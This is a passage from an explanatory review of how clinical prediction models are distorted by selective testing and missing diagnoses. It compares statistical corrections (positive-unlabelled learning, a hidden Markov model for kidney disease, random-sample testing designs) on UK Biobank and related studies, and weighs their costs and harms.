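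The researchers also had some evidence about untested women, because a few attended a later follow-up visit. Among these women, 4.1% of the fifth with the highest predicted risk were diagnosed with cancer during follow-up, compared with 1.6% of the lowest fifth. The AUROC was 0.63 for both tested and untested women, similar to that of standard breast cancer risk models. The model's estimate of the unrecorded part of risk was also associated with family history of breast cancer, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the inputs. Of the fifth of women with the highest estimates, 15.6% had a family history, compared with 7.5% of the lowest fifth.

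The weak point of this correction is the prevalence figure. If the team had used 3% instead of 2%, the estimated average risk in untested women would have tripled, from about 1% to 3%. Breast cancer has good statistics because most cases are eventually diagnosed. For silent seizures or the heparin reaction, published rates often come from patients whom doctors chose to test, so they can carry the same selection bias the correction is supposed to remove. The prevalence also can show only that many cases are missing, not which patients have them.

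### A hidden Markov model for diseases that get worse

Some conditions progress in a known direction, so their stage at diagnosis gives a clue to how long the diagnosis was delayed. If doctors find the disease early in one group and late in another, they may be testing the second group too rarely. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues use this idea to develop a correction for chronic kidney disease.

The study followed 123,460 UK Biobank participants in ten steps of six months. At each step, a person has no disease, early disease (stages 1 and 2) or late disease (stages 3 to 5), and can move only forward through these states. The records show a negative urine test, a diagnosis at an early or late stage, or neither, so the state is not observed directly. This is a hidden Markov model, a chain of unseen states in which each state depends only on the one before and is partly reflected in the data.

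The fitting procedure finds the rates that make the recorded signs most likely:

| Quantity | Estimate per six months |
|---|---|
| Chance of a test with no disease or early disease | 2.5% on average |
| Chance of a test with late disease | 58.4% |
| Chance of moving from early to late disease | 12.5% |

Early disease therefore lasts about four years on average, and most people are not tested during it. Diabetes had the strongest influence on testing. High blood pressure multiplied the odds of an early test by 2.8, and women had 31% lower odds than men.

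The researchers then asked how many people would have been diagnosed within five years if doctors had tested everyone as often as a well-tested reference group. They kept every existing diagnosis, randomly assigned diagnoses to some undiagnosed people using the model's probabilities, and trained an ordinary prediction model on the resulting data.

They measured success by the ratio of observed to expected diagnoses, which is 1 if predicted risks are right on average. For people without diabetes, the ratio was 1.55 for a standard model and 1.01 for the corrected one. But the "observed" diagnoses include those that the hidden Markov model had filled in, so the ratio shows only that the corrected model agrees with the assumptions used to train it. The AUROC was 0.732 with and without the correction, so the correction changed the size of the predicted risks but not how well the model ranked people.

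The target is also the diagnosis rate of the best-tested group, not the true rate of disease. The model estimates that doctors had diagnosed 80% of the kidney disease in people with diabetes by the end of the five years, compared with 58% overall. Testing everyone the way people with diabetes are tested would still leave about a fifth of cases undiagnosed.

The paper is unclear about who the reference group is. The text describes white men with diabetes, high blood pressure and cardiovascular disease who live outside the most deprived areas, but one printed formula sets all of those terms to zero, which would describe people without the three conditions. The corrected risks went up, which fits the text.

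In simulations, the ratio in the undertested group improved from 1.34 to 1.01 when the assumptions held, but the correction was less accurate when they failed. When the test missed 10% of early cases and 5% of late ones, the model estimated a 65% chance of progression per step instead of the true 10%, and the ratio improved only to 1.20. When the disease progressed faster in the undertested group, the model attributed some of the extra late diagnoses to undertesting, so the correction went too far and the ratio fell to 0.90.

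The method suits conditions that steadily worsen until someone notices them, but not a seizure that stops by itself, a porphyria attack that passes or a clot that dissolves, because patients can recover from these without anyone recording that they happened.

### Corrections checked against real blood tests

*The Label Is Not the Disease* compared corrected models with real measurements. The researchers allowed the detection probability to vary between people, put it into Elkan and Noto's formula and used the results to choose people for testing. The table shows how many undiagnosed people with disease-range values they found per 1,000 tested when they used logistic regression and tested the top-scoring 10%.

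| Training data | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded diagnoses | 15.6 | 14.3 | 56.8 |
| Recorded diagnoses, corrected with everyone's blood results | 18.2 | 16.9 | 74.1 |
| Everyone's blood results | 20.5 | 17.2 | 73.3 |
| Recorded diagnoses, corrected with blood results for a random 10% | 16.4 | 15.2 | 61.6 |
| Blood results for a random 10% | 16.8 | 14.2 | 66.1 |

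The correction in the second row clearly helped, and for kidney disease and anaemia it did as well as training on the blood results. With gradient boosting, it did worse than training on the blood results for diabetes and anaemia, and for diabetes it didn't clearly improve on training on recorded diagnoses. But the researchers needed the blood results to estimate the detection probability, and a hospital that had those results could simply train on them.

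The choice of formula also mattered. Dividing recorded risk by the detection probability, which estimates everyone's total risk, raised the anaemia yield only from 56.8 to 59.2. The formula for people without a diagnosis, the group a hospital would choose from, raised it to 74.1.

The last two rows are closer to what a hospital could afford. In each round of training, the researchers used blood results for a random 10% of participants, about 14,000 people. Direct training and correction gave similar results for diabetes and kidney disease, but direct training was better for anaemia. For the anaemia model, blood results from this sample closed more than half of the gap in yield between using recorded diagnoses and using everyone's blood results.

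Training directly on the sample did not help with kidney disease, probably because a random 10% contained only about 50 undiagnosed cases, compared with about 375 for anaemia. The hospital in the running example would have the same problem. About 0.3% of its patients without a diagnosis have the event, so 14,000 random tests would find about 42 cases.

### Testing by design

A hospital can get more from its tests if it combines targeted and random testing. Suppose it uses Model A, which flags 5,375 of 100,000 patients and finds 400 of the 500 events. The hospital gives the reference test to every flagged patient and to a random 5% of the other 94,625, about 10,100 tests in total. This calculation ignores tests that doctors order for their own reasons and assumes that the reference test makes no errors.

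The flagged patients include 400 cases and the unflagged patients include 100. A random 5% sample of the unflagged patients will contain about five cases. Each of those five represents 20 cases, because each had a 1 in 20 chance of selection. The estimated total is therefore 400 + 5 × 20 = 500, with a standard error of about 45.

| Plan | Tests | Cases found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients only | 5,375 | 400 | At least 400 |
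| Random patients only | 10,100 | About 50 | 500, give or take 67 |
| Flagged patients and a random 5% of the rest | 10,100 | About 405 | 500, give or take 45 |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 500 | 500 |

Testing only flagged patients finds nearly as many cases with half the tests, but it can't show how many the model missed. The extra 4,700 tests find about five more cases, and they let the hospital estimate sensitivity without guessing why doctors order tests. With five cases in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for the total number of cases is roughly 430 to 630, so the model's sensitivity is between about 63% and 93%.

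Naaktgeboren and colleagues call this pattern "data missing by study design" and recommend it when a disease is rare, as in screening. One of their examples is a study of visual inspection for cervical cancer. Only a random subset of the women whose inspection looked normal had the reference test, a closer examination with biopsies. The correction uses the same weighting as the Begg and Greenes method, but the researchers set the chance of being tested themselves instead of inferring it.

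A smaller sample saves money but can mislead. If the hospital tested a random 1% of unflagged patients, it would have a 37% chance of finding none of the 100 missed cases (0.99¹⁰⁰), and the model's sensitivity would appear to be 100%. Any missed case it found would count 100 times, both in the estimate and in any model trained on the results. Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, note that weighting is known to destabilise training when the chance of selection is extreme. They suggest predicting only for people who resemble the patients with known outcomes. That avoids some bad predictions, but an early warning system would then make no predictions for the kinds of patients doctors don't test.

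Random testing can also find a type of case that is missing from the records. In the earlier example, 1,000 confused patients with kidney failure were all labeled "no seizure", though 50 of them had seizures. Testing a random 5% of these patients, or 50 people, would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one seizure. One or two cases would be enough to show that some of the labels are wrong, but too few to train a model.

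#### Harm and cost

An unflagged patient in this example has about a 1 in 950 chance of having the event, so the test is unlikely to help that patient. Its main purpose is to improve the care of others. Whether this is acceptable depends on how the test affects the patients who take it.

If the event is a lung clot, the random sample would require about 4,700 CT scans. If one scan in 900 leads to a later cancer, these scans would cause about five cancers and find about five clots. Scanning random patients for this purpose would be very hard to justify.

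In the study of suspected heparin reactions described earlier, the antibody blood test was positive in 6% of the patients without the reaction. At that rate, 4,700 random tests would produce about 280 false positives, and each would need the functional test before anyone changed treatment. Finding one case of porphyria by random testing would cost about $7 million, even with the $70 urine test.

For the weights to be correct, the patients whom the hospital selects must also have the test. In the Californian porphyria study, only ten of the 372 people contacted had it. If the people who accept are sicker or more worried than those who decline, they are another selected sample, and the hospital again has to guess about everyone else.

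Finding more cases may not help patients. In the trial of implanted heart monitors described earlier, monitoring led to more diagnoses of atrial fibrillation but did not significantly reduce strokes. Naaktgeboren and colleagues point out that even an unbiased study of accuracy doesn't always show whether a test improves care, and that a study comparing patients' outcomes may be needed.

#### Programmes that have done it

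Several of the studies already described, including UK Biobank and the surgical study of heart injury, tested people whether or not a doctor suspected disease.

The trial of an ECG model for atrial fibrillation comes closest to the combined design, because it offered heart monitors to people with low scores as well as high ones. Without the low-scoring group, the researchers would not have been able to tell whether the model was better than picking people at random.

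The Oregon and California porphyria studies tested only people whom a model had selected, so their negative results couldn't show whether the models had failed. Porphyria is so rare that testing a random sample would not have settled that question. A sample of practical size would be more informative if it were drawn from relatives of known patients, or from everyone who comes to an emergency department with unexplained abdominal pain, because porphyria is more common in those groups.

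### What each remedy leaves untouched

None of these remedies makes the event more common or adds an input to the model, so rarity and missing information remain. The remedies differ in what they do about the other four causes of failure.

| Remedy | Selective testing | Diagnostic delay | Flawed scoring | Absent case types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-unlabelled learning | Repaired if detection probabilities are right | Untouched | Depends on the same probabilities | Untouched |
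| Pseudo-labels | Repaired if the record contains all of the doctors' reasons for testing | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Bayesian model | Repaired if the prevalence is right | Untouched | Untouched | May show that cases are missing, but not which |
| Hidden Markov model | Reduced to the level of the best-tested group | Reduced for diseases that steadily worsen | Untouched | Untouched |
| Tests for flagged patients | Repaired for flagged patients only | Untouched | Gives the true positive predictive value | Found only if the model flags them |
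| Tests for flagged patients and a random sample | Repaired | Repaired only if the tests are repeated | Repaired | Found if the sample is large enough |

Delay is the hardest of the four for a testing programme to correct, because only repeated tests can date the start of an event. A hospital that wants a model to predict clots a day ahead would have to test the same patients every day or two, including those who feel well. The 4,700 random tests would then cover only a few hundred patients.

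Even with complete and correct labels, a model is limited by its inputs. In UK Biobank, gradient boosting models trained on everyone's blood results had no missing labels to correct, yet their AUROCs for finding undiagnosed people were 0.68 for diabetes, 0.71 for anaemia and 0.82 for kidney disease. A recent blood sugar result would improve the diabetes model most, but the model was meant to help decide who gets that test.
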